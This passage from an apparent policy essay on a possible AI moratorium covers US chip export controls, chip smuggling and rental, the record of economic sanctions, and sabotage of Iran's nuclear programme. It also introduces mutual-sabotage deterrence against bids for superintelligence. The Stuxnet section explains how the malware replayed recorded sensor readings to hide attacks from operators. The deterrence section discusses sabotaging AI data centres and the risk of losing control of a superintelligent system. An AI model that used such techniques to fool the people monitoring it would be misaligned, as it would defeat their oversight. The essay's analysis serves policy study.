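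At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that is hard to reconcile with this figure. It says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and at the same price those would cost around $18 billion. Whatever the true number, the Chinese government did much of the blocking. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

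### Renting chips abroad

The October 2023 rule also stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China. It didn't specify whether a data centre in the third country could buy the chips for itself and rent their computing power to that company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

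A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls through remote access. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A large frontier training run would take about 21 years on 750 H100s, although they could answer a great many users' questions.

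The limit covers both single data centres and linked ones that share their work. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of 20 unconnected operators, giving it 14,000 chips for serving customers or generating training data. It couldn't easily combine them for one training run, because connected sites would be counted together towards the limit. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Operators that later start serving Chinese customers above the limit need a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

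The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia's data-centre business $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue next year. For comparison, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the whole Chinese AI market at $50 billion. If both figures are roughly right, Chinese companies were renting about as much computing abroad as they would have bought at home. (Nvidia expects to sell the chips to other customers instead.)

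The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress hasn't passed that law. BIS now says its 2023 rule banned such rentals all along, although companies relied on its earlier advice.

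The government is also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who describe Kessler pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Export controls need years of consistent policy to work, but these controls have changed direction about once a year.

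### Smuggling

Smugglers usually sell the chips to a front company in a third country, which relabels them and ships them on. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. A month later, prosecutors in Texas announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Their network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which would be roughly 5,000 chips.

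In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that went to Malaysia. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a large Californian server maker, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. In November the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, after investigating for more than two years whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

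The largest known case involved manufacturing. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips after front companies placed the orders. A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip. Huawei's better chips use two dies each, so that would be enough for about a million of them.

Prosecutions can't show the total amount of smuggling because they miss the smugglers who succeed. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In one place, 140,000 H100s could complete a large frontier training run in about six weeks. But smuggled chips usually end up scattered among many buyers, which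 makes them more useful for running models than for training the largest ones.

Huang said for years that there was no evidence of diversion. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang told two House committees under oath on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but didn't specifically say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he also couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. This matters for a moratorium too, because a treaty's chip census would begin with the manufacturers' sales records.

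### What the controls have cost China

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues for Epoch AI, found that by March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputing power in its dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide their machines, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

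Chinese-made chips haven't yet made up the difference. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, a former US official, used a much higher figure of about 800,000 in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Even so, he calculated that Huawei's chips would provide only 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% by 2027 as Nvidia improved faster.

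These percentages matter for a race, but the absolute number of chips matters more for a moratorium. If Kessler's lower figure is right and each Huawei chip does half the work of an H100, one year's production would equal 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a large frontier training run in two months. Controls can therefore keep China far behind the United States without denying it enough chips to build dangerous AI.

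Export controls have also affected China's AI models less than its chips, since Chinese models trail American ones by only months. Chinese developers have adopted efficient algorithms, distilled American models and rented chips abroad. Much of the controls' potential effect depends on stopping chip rental and smuggling, which the Institute for Progress expected to supply a large share of China's advanced computing.

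*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could leave Chinese models further behind through 2027. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and the Chinese analysts in it accept that the controls could partly restrict access to advanced computing. They are more optimistic about cheap AI services, which can run on domestic chips. Nobody can observe what China would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, so all estimates of the total effect are uncertain. There is good evidence that the controls delay China's AI programme, but none that they could stop it.

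### How often do sanctions change a government's mind?

The United States could try to persuade China to stop its AI programme by imposing sanctions on its wider economy. Researchers have collected hundreds of past cases to study whether sanctions work, and their answers differ mostly because they define success differently.

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott built the best-known collection of sanctions cases, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which they expanded with Barbara Oegg for the 2007 edition. They give each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession (3) to which sanctions contributed substantially (3) qualifies.

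Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only 5 of the 40 cases listed as successes. He attributed 18 of the others to the use or threat of force. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had conceded. He classed 6 as trade disputes or otherwise not economic sanctions, and judged the remaining 3 unclear. Elliott replied that sanctions and force often work together, so a sanction can contribute to a result without producing it alone.

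The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) project also includes cases in which a government only threatened sanctions. This addresses a serious flaw in the older data, which missed successful threats because they never became sanctions.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 2007 | 174, from 1914 to 2000 | A score of at least 9 out of 16 | 34% |
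| Pape, 1997 | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | The target concedes, and nothing else explains it better | Under 5% |
| TIES (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | The target gives in wholly or partly; a broader count adds negotiated settlements | Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of imposed sanctions |

None of these averages applies directly to China. Many TIES cases concern trade or environmental disputes, in which a government can concede without giving up much. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in about half of the cases where the country imposing them wanted a modest change, but in only about 30% where it wanted a major one. Giving up frontier AI would be a major concession, and few targets in the data had an economy close to the size of China's.

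Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the observed success rate also leaves out most of what sanctions achieve. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made sanctions against nuclear proliferators much more likely. Leaders who depended on American trade or protection could now see that a bomb programme would put it at risk, so they didn't start one. The leaders who went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

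This effect could be large. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other 5 start a programme, and sanctions stop 1. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20%, although threatened and imposed sanctions together stopped 16 of the 20 governments, or 80%.

Miller supports his argument with statistics on nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000. There were few such programmes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American alliances may also explain some of the restraint. But his argument fits South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection and backed away from weapons work in the 1970s under American pressure.

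If Miller is right, sanctions would be most useful against countries that haven't begun a frontier AI programme and need American or Chinese goods. A small state considering hosting laboratories that a moratorium had shut down elsewhere would have a lot to lose from them. But China started long ago and can survive without American trade, so it resembles the governments that sanctions have usually failed to stop.

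### Iran under sanctions

Iran provides evidence both for and against the idea that pressure works. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006 and tightened them until 2010. In those years the sanctions mostly targeted nuclear goods, weapons and particular companies. Iran kept installing centrifuges, and the number rose from a few hundred to about 19,000 by 2013.

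The United States and Europe then targeted Iran's income. From late 2011 the United States threatened penalties against foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and in July 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to little more than 1 million, and its economy shrank by roughly 7% in 2012. The following year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the sanctions, and his government signed an interim nuclear agreement that November.

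Pressure almost certainly contributed to the 2015 deal. But the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and talks moved quickly only after that. The deal would probably count as a success for sanctions under Hufbauer and colleagues' method. It is a doubtful case under Pape's stricter test, because Israel was threatening to bomb Iran throughout.

After Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018, he reimposed sanctions in a campaign called "maximum pressure". His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed 12 demands, including an end to all enrichment. The economic damage was at least as severe as before, and by 2020 Iran was exporting only a few hundred thousand barrels of oil a day. This time, however, the nuclear programme grew. By November 2020 Iran had about 2,440 kilograms of enriched uranium, 12 times the deal's limit of about 203 kilograms (the amount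 in 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas). By June 2025, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, it had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, at about 42 kilograms per bomb.

Sanctions weren't the only influence on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran took some of its largest steps soon after acts of sabotage, and by 2023 China was buying most of Iran's oil exports, which weakened the pressure. Still, similar economic pain led Iran to limit enrichment when it could get relief for a partial concession, but not when the United States demanded nearly everything and had just broken its side of the earlier deal. A Chinese government under American sanctions would probably weigh both episodes.

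### What China can withhold

Iran could do little damage to the American economy in retaliation, but China can do a great deal because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and armed forces need. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

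In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after the Biden administration announced new chip controls. On its own, the ban gave China limited leverage. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, roughly 0.01% of its annual output.

Rare earths gave China far more leverage. Some of these 17 metals are used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and computer drives, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, and within weeks some carmakers had to pause production. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls, covering foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. A truce agreed by Trump and Xi at the end of that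 month suspended the wider rare-earth controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

The truce has so far survived the latest chip rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, complaining that the rule broke understandings between the two presidents. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

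This short extension maintains the threat without carrying it out, and the threat limits how far Washington can go. An American government that imposed Iran-style sanctions on China would have to accept idle car factories and weapons shortages at home, perhaps for years while it built its own mines and refineries. China showed in 2025 that it would use this leverage in a trade dispute, so it would surely use it to protect a programme it considered vital.

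### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that a ban on chip sales pushes China to build its own industry. He repeated this in written remarks to lawmakers on 1 December, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). He argues that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy American chips, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Nvidia would make a lot of money if Congress agreed, though his argument could still be right.

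Part of this argument is clearly right. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to use worse domestic ones. The controls gave domestic chipmakers orders, money and customers who report faults, all of which help a young industry improve.

But China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency official policy the following year. The H200 episode also tests Huang's theory fairly directly. When the United States reopened sales, the Chinese government restricted imports and told companies to use domestic chips. Renewed access didn't restore dependence, although a sceptic could reply that Beijing had learned from three years of American controls never to rely on Nvidia again.

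Besides customers, Chinese chipmakers lack lithography machines and fast memory, and extra orders can't quickly make up for either. Selling China the machines therefore helps it make its own chips much more than selling it finished chips does. A government that wanted to slow China for as long as possible would give priority to restricting the machines. If it blocked only the chips, Chinese factories would have both the customers and the equipment to replace American suppliers.

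The controls probably have the effects that both sides claim, leaving China with less computing power now and giving it more reason to become self-sufficient later. Once it is self-sufficient, the controls will stop working, so the United States can expect to have less leverage in ten years than it has today.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

The controls could help bring about a moratorium if the United States were willing to loosen them in exchange for inspections. Xi has already asked for looser controls, so China might agree. The United States could, for example, license the export of a known number of chips to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. Inspectors of a global ban would need much the same information that some governments have already begun to require from companies. The H200 rule required buyers to screen their own customers, and exporters to data centres abroad now have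 to keep records of who uses the chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use.

Controls can also make a ban easier to break. Smuggling scatters chips among owners who have good reason to hide them from a census. If China had a separate supply chain, inspectors could not rely on the records of TSMC and its suppliers alone and would also need access to Chinese factories. Both problems get worse the longer the controls last without an agreement.

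The purpose of the controls may matter more than their strictness. The Trump administration defends them as a way to keep America's lead, and a Chinese leader who believes that will suspect that a moratorium has the same purpose. To convince him otherwise, the United States would have to accept limits on its own laboratories at the same time. It would also have to make a believable promise to lift the controls, and that promise may get harder to make next year. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, expects both parties in the new Congress to support legislation on chip exports, according to Tao, and a president can't trade away restrictions written into law.

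For now, the controls haven't stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking, even though the United States issued its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen summit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best chance of preventing further controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. That gives China a reason to keep negotiating, at least until the pause on its wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January.

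## What did sabotage achieve against Iran's centrifuges?

Sanctions gave Iran's leaders a reason to limit their nuclear programme. The saboteurs who attacked the uranium plant at Natanz tried to make its machines fail, whatever the leaders wanted. Their best-known weapon was Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010 and then published analyses of. No other sabotage of a strategic programme is as well documented, but outsiders know much more about what the code could do to a centrifuge than about what it actually did.

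### A plant full of machines that break

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. To separate them, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a rotor, a tube that spins about a thousand times a second. The heavier molecules concentrate towards the wall, so the gas near the middle has a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235.

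One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many into a cascade. Each stage passes its slightly enriched gas forward to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the cascades at Natanz, each of which had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages and produced low-enriched uranium of about 3.5%. Ralph Langner is a German industrial security specialist who did much of the early analysis of Stuxnet.

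Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, came from an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen. It broke often, but Iran could make new ones faster than the old ones failed. Valves cut a failing machine out of its cascade while the others kept running. If too many machines in one stage failed, gas pressure built up, so Iran added exhaust valves to release it. Langner thinks Iran couldn't have kept enriching uranium without this protection system. Because of the system, operators were also used to seeing failed machines on their screens, so a few more wouldn't have looked like an attack.

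### How the code got in and what it did

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. According to Langner, the attackers infected the computers of outside contractors, who carried the code into the plant on laptops and memory sticks. The code then moved from an engineer's computer to the industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors.

An early version of Stuxnet, which somebody submitted to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, closed valves to trap gas inside a cascade so that the rising pressure strained the rotors. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop, so the operators and their alarm software received only normal readings.

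The version that followed in 2009 changed the speed of the rotors. It first drove them far above their normal speed for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it ordered them almost to a stop and back up again, which took 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it returned to the first attack. This version didn't need a recording. It suspended the controller's normal program, so any screen showing the speed would have stayed at the last normal value, and nobody expects that number to change anyway. (Many accounts mix up the two versions and attach the 21-second loop to the attack on rotor speed.)

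Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated the effect of the higher speed in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group that follows nuclear programmes. Stuxnet ordered the IR-1 to spin at 1,410 turns a second, 33% above its nominal speed of 1,064. The stress in a thin spinning tube is roughly its density times the square of its wall speed, so this increase raises the stress by about 76%. The wall would then move at 443 metres a second, and the aluminium rotor breaks at around 440 to 450.

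But the motors might never have reached that speed. The code raised the speed by about 0.35 turns a second every second, or 317 turns a second over 15 minutes. A rotor starting at 1,007 turns a second, a speed Iran often used to reduce breakages, would have reached only 1,324 before the attack ended. Rotors vibrate violently at certain speeds, so some might still have broken, but many could have survived. Langner says the second attack slowed the rotors almost to a standstill, while Albright and colleagues think it may have slowed them by less than 200 turns a second before it ended.

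Langner thinks the attackers meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iranian engineers doubt their own competence, rather than wreck the plant at once. They had code that could disable the protection system, but they left that code inactive during the attacks on rotor speed.

Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted building Stuxnet. In June 2012, David Sanger reported in the *New York Times*, citing officials who had taken part, that the two countries built it together in an operation named Olympic Games. President Bush began the operation and President Obama expanded it. According to Sanger, one purpose was to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Iran.

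### What inspectors saw at Natanz

IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges every few months, and Albright and colleagues compiled the counts. The total peaked at 8,692 on 2 November 2009. Most of the trouble was in one of the plant's three halls, module A26, which held 18 cascades.

| Date of count | Cascades enriching, whole plant | A26: enriching | A26: under vacuum, no uranium | A26: out of service |
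|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the winter of 2009–10 Iran disconnected 11 cascades, with 1,804 centrifuges between them, of the 18 in A26. It was also emptying two cascades in another hall. Albright and colleagues estimate that it removed and replaced about 1,000 machines. Officials close to the IAEA told them that up to 10% of IR-1s might fail in a normal year. About 5,900 were spinning in early November, so at that rate Iran would have lost about 150 over the next three months. The estimated 1,000 is well above that, even allowing for a bad batch.

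Stuxnet is the most likely cause of the failures in A26, but nobody has proved it. Albright and colleagues considered poor manufacturing, but that wouldn't explain why the machines ran for so long before they failed. The timing also fits Stuxnet, since Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". He claimed that it did no harm, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. However, Stuxnet's attack on rotor speed targeted two makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed, and Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz used either.

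Natanz's output of low-enriched uranium, measured as hexafluoride gas, rose from roughly 80 kilograms a month in 2009 to roughly 120 from early 2010. By 2011 it was making about 150 kilograms a month from 5,860 centrifuges, according to Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*. Output per centrifuge, however, fell from about 32 grams a month in early 2010 to about 26. The plant also stopped enriching briefly in November 2010 without explanation. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, wondered whether Stuxnet was the reason. Iran may equally have shut the cascades down to clean its computers.

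### Two years, a few months or nothing

Estimates of the delay range from about two years to less than nothing.

| Source | Estimated effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Albright and colleagues | About 1,000 centrifuges lost and slower expansion in 2010, but no delay in stockpiling uranium | Inspectors' counts |
| Langner | About two years | The code and the plant's design |
| Barzashka | No proven setback, and perhaps a net benefit to Iran | Public data on enrichment |
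| Lindsay | At best a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment | The case's technical and strategic record |

In February 2011, Albright's group gave a fuller assessment, reported in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). It found that the attack had shaken the Iranians, delayed the plant's expansion and used up a limited supply of spare centrifuges, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Later that year, Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran’s Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered, though the attack might also have delayed its more advanced centrifuges.

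Ivanka Barzashka was much more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (*RUSI Journal*, 2013). She called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and found the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed. She thought Iran might even have gained, presumably because Stuxnet's discovery exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay concluded that cyber weapons can marginally help a strong state against a weaker one, but are harder to build and easier to defend against than most people assume. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes his view that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best.

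Much of this disagreement is about what to count. The uranium stockpile shows no setback, since it grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium, however, fell from about 4,600 in August 2009 and didn't pass that level again until around November 2010. By this measure Iran lost about 15 months, although the decline may have begun before Stuxnet had much effect.

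The estimated effect of Stuxnet also depends on the baseline. In early 2010, 23 cascades made about 120 kilograms a month, or 5.2 each. If the 11 disconnected cascades had done equally well, they would have added another 57 kilograms. Output was therefore 40 kilograms a month higher than in 2009, but could have been 57 lower than that of an undamaged plant. The second comparison probably overstates Stuxnet's effect, because Iran already had 17 other cascades standing idle before the breakages and so doesn't seem to have been short of machines.

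Langner and Albright's ISIS group also disagree about those idle machines. Langner counts about 5,000 centrifuges in reserve in the summer of 2010, so he thinks destroying every working machine at once would have delayed Iran by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues list what seem to be largely the same machines as installed but not enriching, and treat them partly as a sign of trouble.

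Langner's estimate of a two-year delay is also the hardest to check. It agrees with the 18 months to two years that Sanger found in the Obama administration's internal estimates, but the officials who made those estimates had reason to overstate their own operation's success. Langner concedes that the outcome at Natanz is unclear, and he doesn't derive his estimate from the inspectors' counts. Those counts are consistent with a delay of perhaps a year in expanding the plant and no delay in accumulating uranium.

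### What Stuxnet cost its makers

The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme (Lindsay, in Lindsay and Kello, *A Cyber Disagreement*, 2014). That sum covered more than Stuxnet but excluded the cost of the intelligence agencies that made the operation possible. The attackers needed years of reconnaissance. Langner thinks they must also have tested the code on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium gas, because empty machines behave differently. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (*International Security*) uses a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet to challenge the common belief that cyberattacks are cheaper than defences.

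Secrecy also limited the damage the attackers could do. If hundreds of centrifuges had shattered in an afternoon, Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. The attackers therefore had to keep the losses low enough to look like bad luck, which gave Iran time to replace the machines.

The sabotage was eventually exposed. The 2009 version of Stuxnet could copy itself between computers, apparently because the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant. Contractors carried it to their other clients, and it infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. It did little physical harm outside the plant because it looked for a very specific arrangement of equipment. In June 2010 a small Belarusian security company, VirusBlokAda, found it, and within months researchers had published much of how it worked. Iran got their analysis and the software patches free. According to Langner, the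 attackers had no way to switch off the code already running on the controllers.

Cyberattacks then hit Iran's adversaries. In August 2012 a virus known as Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company. It disrupted the company's offices for weeks but didn't stop oil production. Starting the next month, floods of junk traffic repeatedly blocked the websites of large American banks. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, saying they worked for companies employed by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The indictment listed 46 targets, mostly banks and other financial firms, and put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

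American officials blamed Iran for Shamoon too, and Iran denied it. A leaked US National Security Agency memo from April 2013 described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. It linked Shamoon instead to a virus that had wiped computers in Iran's oil industry in April 2012. Europe had also just stopped buying Iranian oil. So Stuxnet was probably one of several causes of the retaliation. None of these attacks came close to starting a war, but most of their victims had played no part in the original sabotage.

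### Killings and explosions

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers also killed four Iranian scientists linked to the nuclear programme, mostly with bombs attached to their cars or planted beside them. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. The United States denied any involvement, while Israel generally neither confirmed nor denied a role. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb in November 2010 and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization within months.

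No one has measured how much the killings slowed the work. They may have frightened able people away, but the programme already employed thousands, and the number of centrifuges roughly doubled while Abbasi was in charge.

In July 2020, after the nuclear deal had begun to collapse, an explosion and fire at Natanz destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Iran responded by starting to build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. That November, gunmen or a remote-controlled gun (accounts differ) killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western agencies regarded as the father of Iran's earlier weapons work. Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and restrictions on inspectors.

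In April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iranian officials first said the plant was unharmed, then later admitted losing centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and within a week began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. Two months later a drone attack damaged a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran then removed the IAEA's cameras from the workshop, suggested that saboteurs might have used them, and kept new ones out for about six months.

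These steps had several causes. Iran was already breaking the deal's limits in response to American sanctions, and it wanted leverage in the talks then under way in Vienna, but each attack also gave Iranian hardliners a reason to go further. The loss of the cameras should worry anyone designing an AI moratorium, because a government that suspects inspectors of helping saboteurs will let them see less. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran, which suggests that neither was confident that 15 years of sabotage had been enough.

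### What an AI data centre has in common with Natanz

Natanz was an unusually good target for sabotage. Iran did most of its enrichment at this one known site, with thousands of identical machines that a small change in speed or pressure could break. The operators trusted their screens and expected machines to fail regularly. The plant also depended on contractors and on imported parts, some of which had already been deliberately damaged before they arrived. Albright and colleagues mention power units from Turkey that a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with.

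A large AI data centre shares several of these conditions. It is easy to locate, holds thousands of identical chips and depends on outside suppliers for its power, cooling and software. Its operators are also used to failures, so an extra fault could easily go unnoticed. Meta reported in 2024 that one training job on 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

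AI chips are less fragile than centrifuges because they have no rotors to shatter. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so after a failure they can resume from the last copy, in another building if necessary. Iran could keep the uranium it had already enriched, but it couldn't copy it. But Iran made its own centrifuges, while a country under export controls might wait a long time to replace advanced chips.

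The biggest difference between Iran's nuclear programme and AI development is probably time. Iran's programme lasted decades, so a lost year mattered little in the end. A large frontier training run might last two months, and an attack that struck every 27 days, as Stuxnet did, would hit it only twice. A saboteur would have to do more damage each time and would be easier to catch. But if two countries are only months apart, even a short delay could decide which of them develops advanced AI first.

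## Would the threat of sabotage stop a rival from racing to superintelligence?

If Langner is right, the people who sabotaged Natanz wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves, so the attack could delay Iran but couldn't warn it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would depend on each power warning its rivals that it will wreck any attempt to dominate the world with AI, in the hope that none of them tries.

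The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

### The four premises

The argument starts from the claim that one country's lead in superintelligence would threaten every other country's survival. With sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers, that country could design new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including defences good enough to stop nuclear missiles. It might promise to use them peacefully, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. Rivals also have reason to fear the project failing, because they would suffer along with everyone else if its developers lost control of the system.

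The second premise is that rivals can see such a bid coming, because it needs enormous data centres and most AI companies guard their secrets badly. The third is that rivals can disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that these data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The fourth is that governments know all this. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project before it is finished has little reason to start it.

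Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about a bid that uses an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems, with hardly any human involvement. They distinguish this from current practice, in which AI helps human researchers. In a recursion, a small lead could grow very quickly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They describe MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, much as mutual assured destruction did in the Cold War. But they also want governments to preserve MAIM and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this confuses a prediction with a recommendation. The two do need separate arguments, because governments might well threaten each other's data centres without making the world safer.

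*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, but one that is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed version of the argument, expects Vladimir Putin to threaten sabotage too, because he has little chance of getting superintelligence first. But Russia has few frontier AI projects for its rivals to sabotage in return, so the threat would be mostly one-sided. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

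### The escalation ladder

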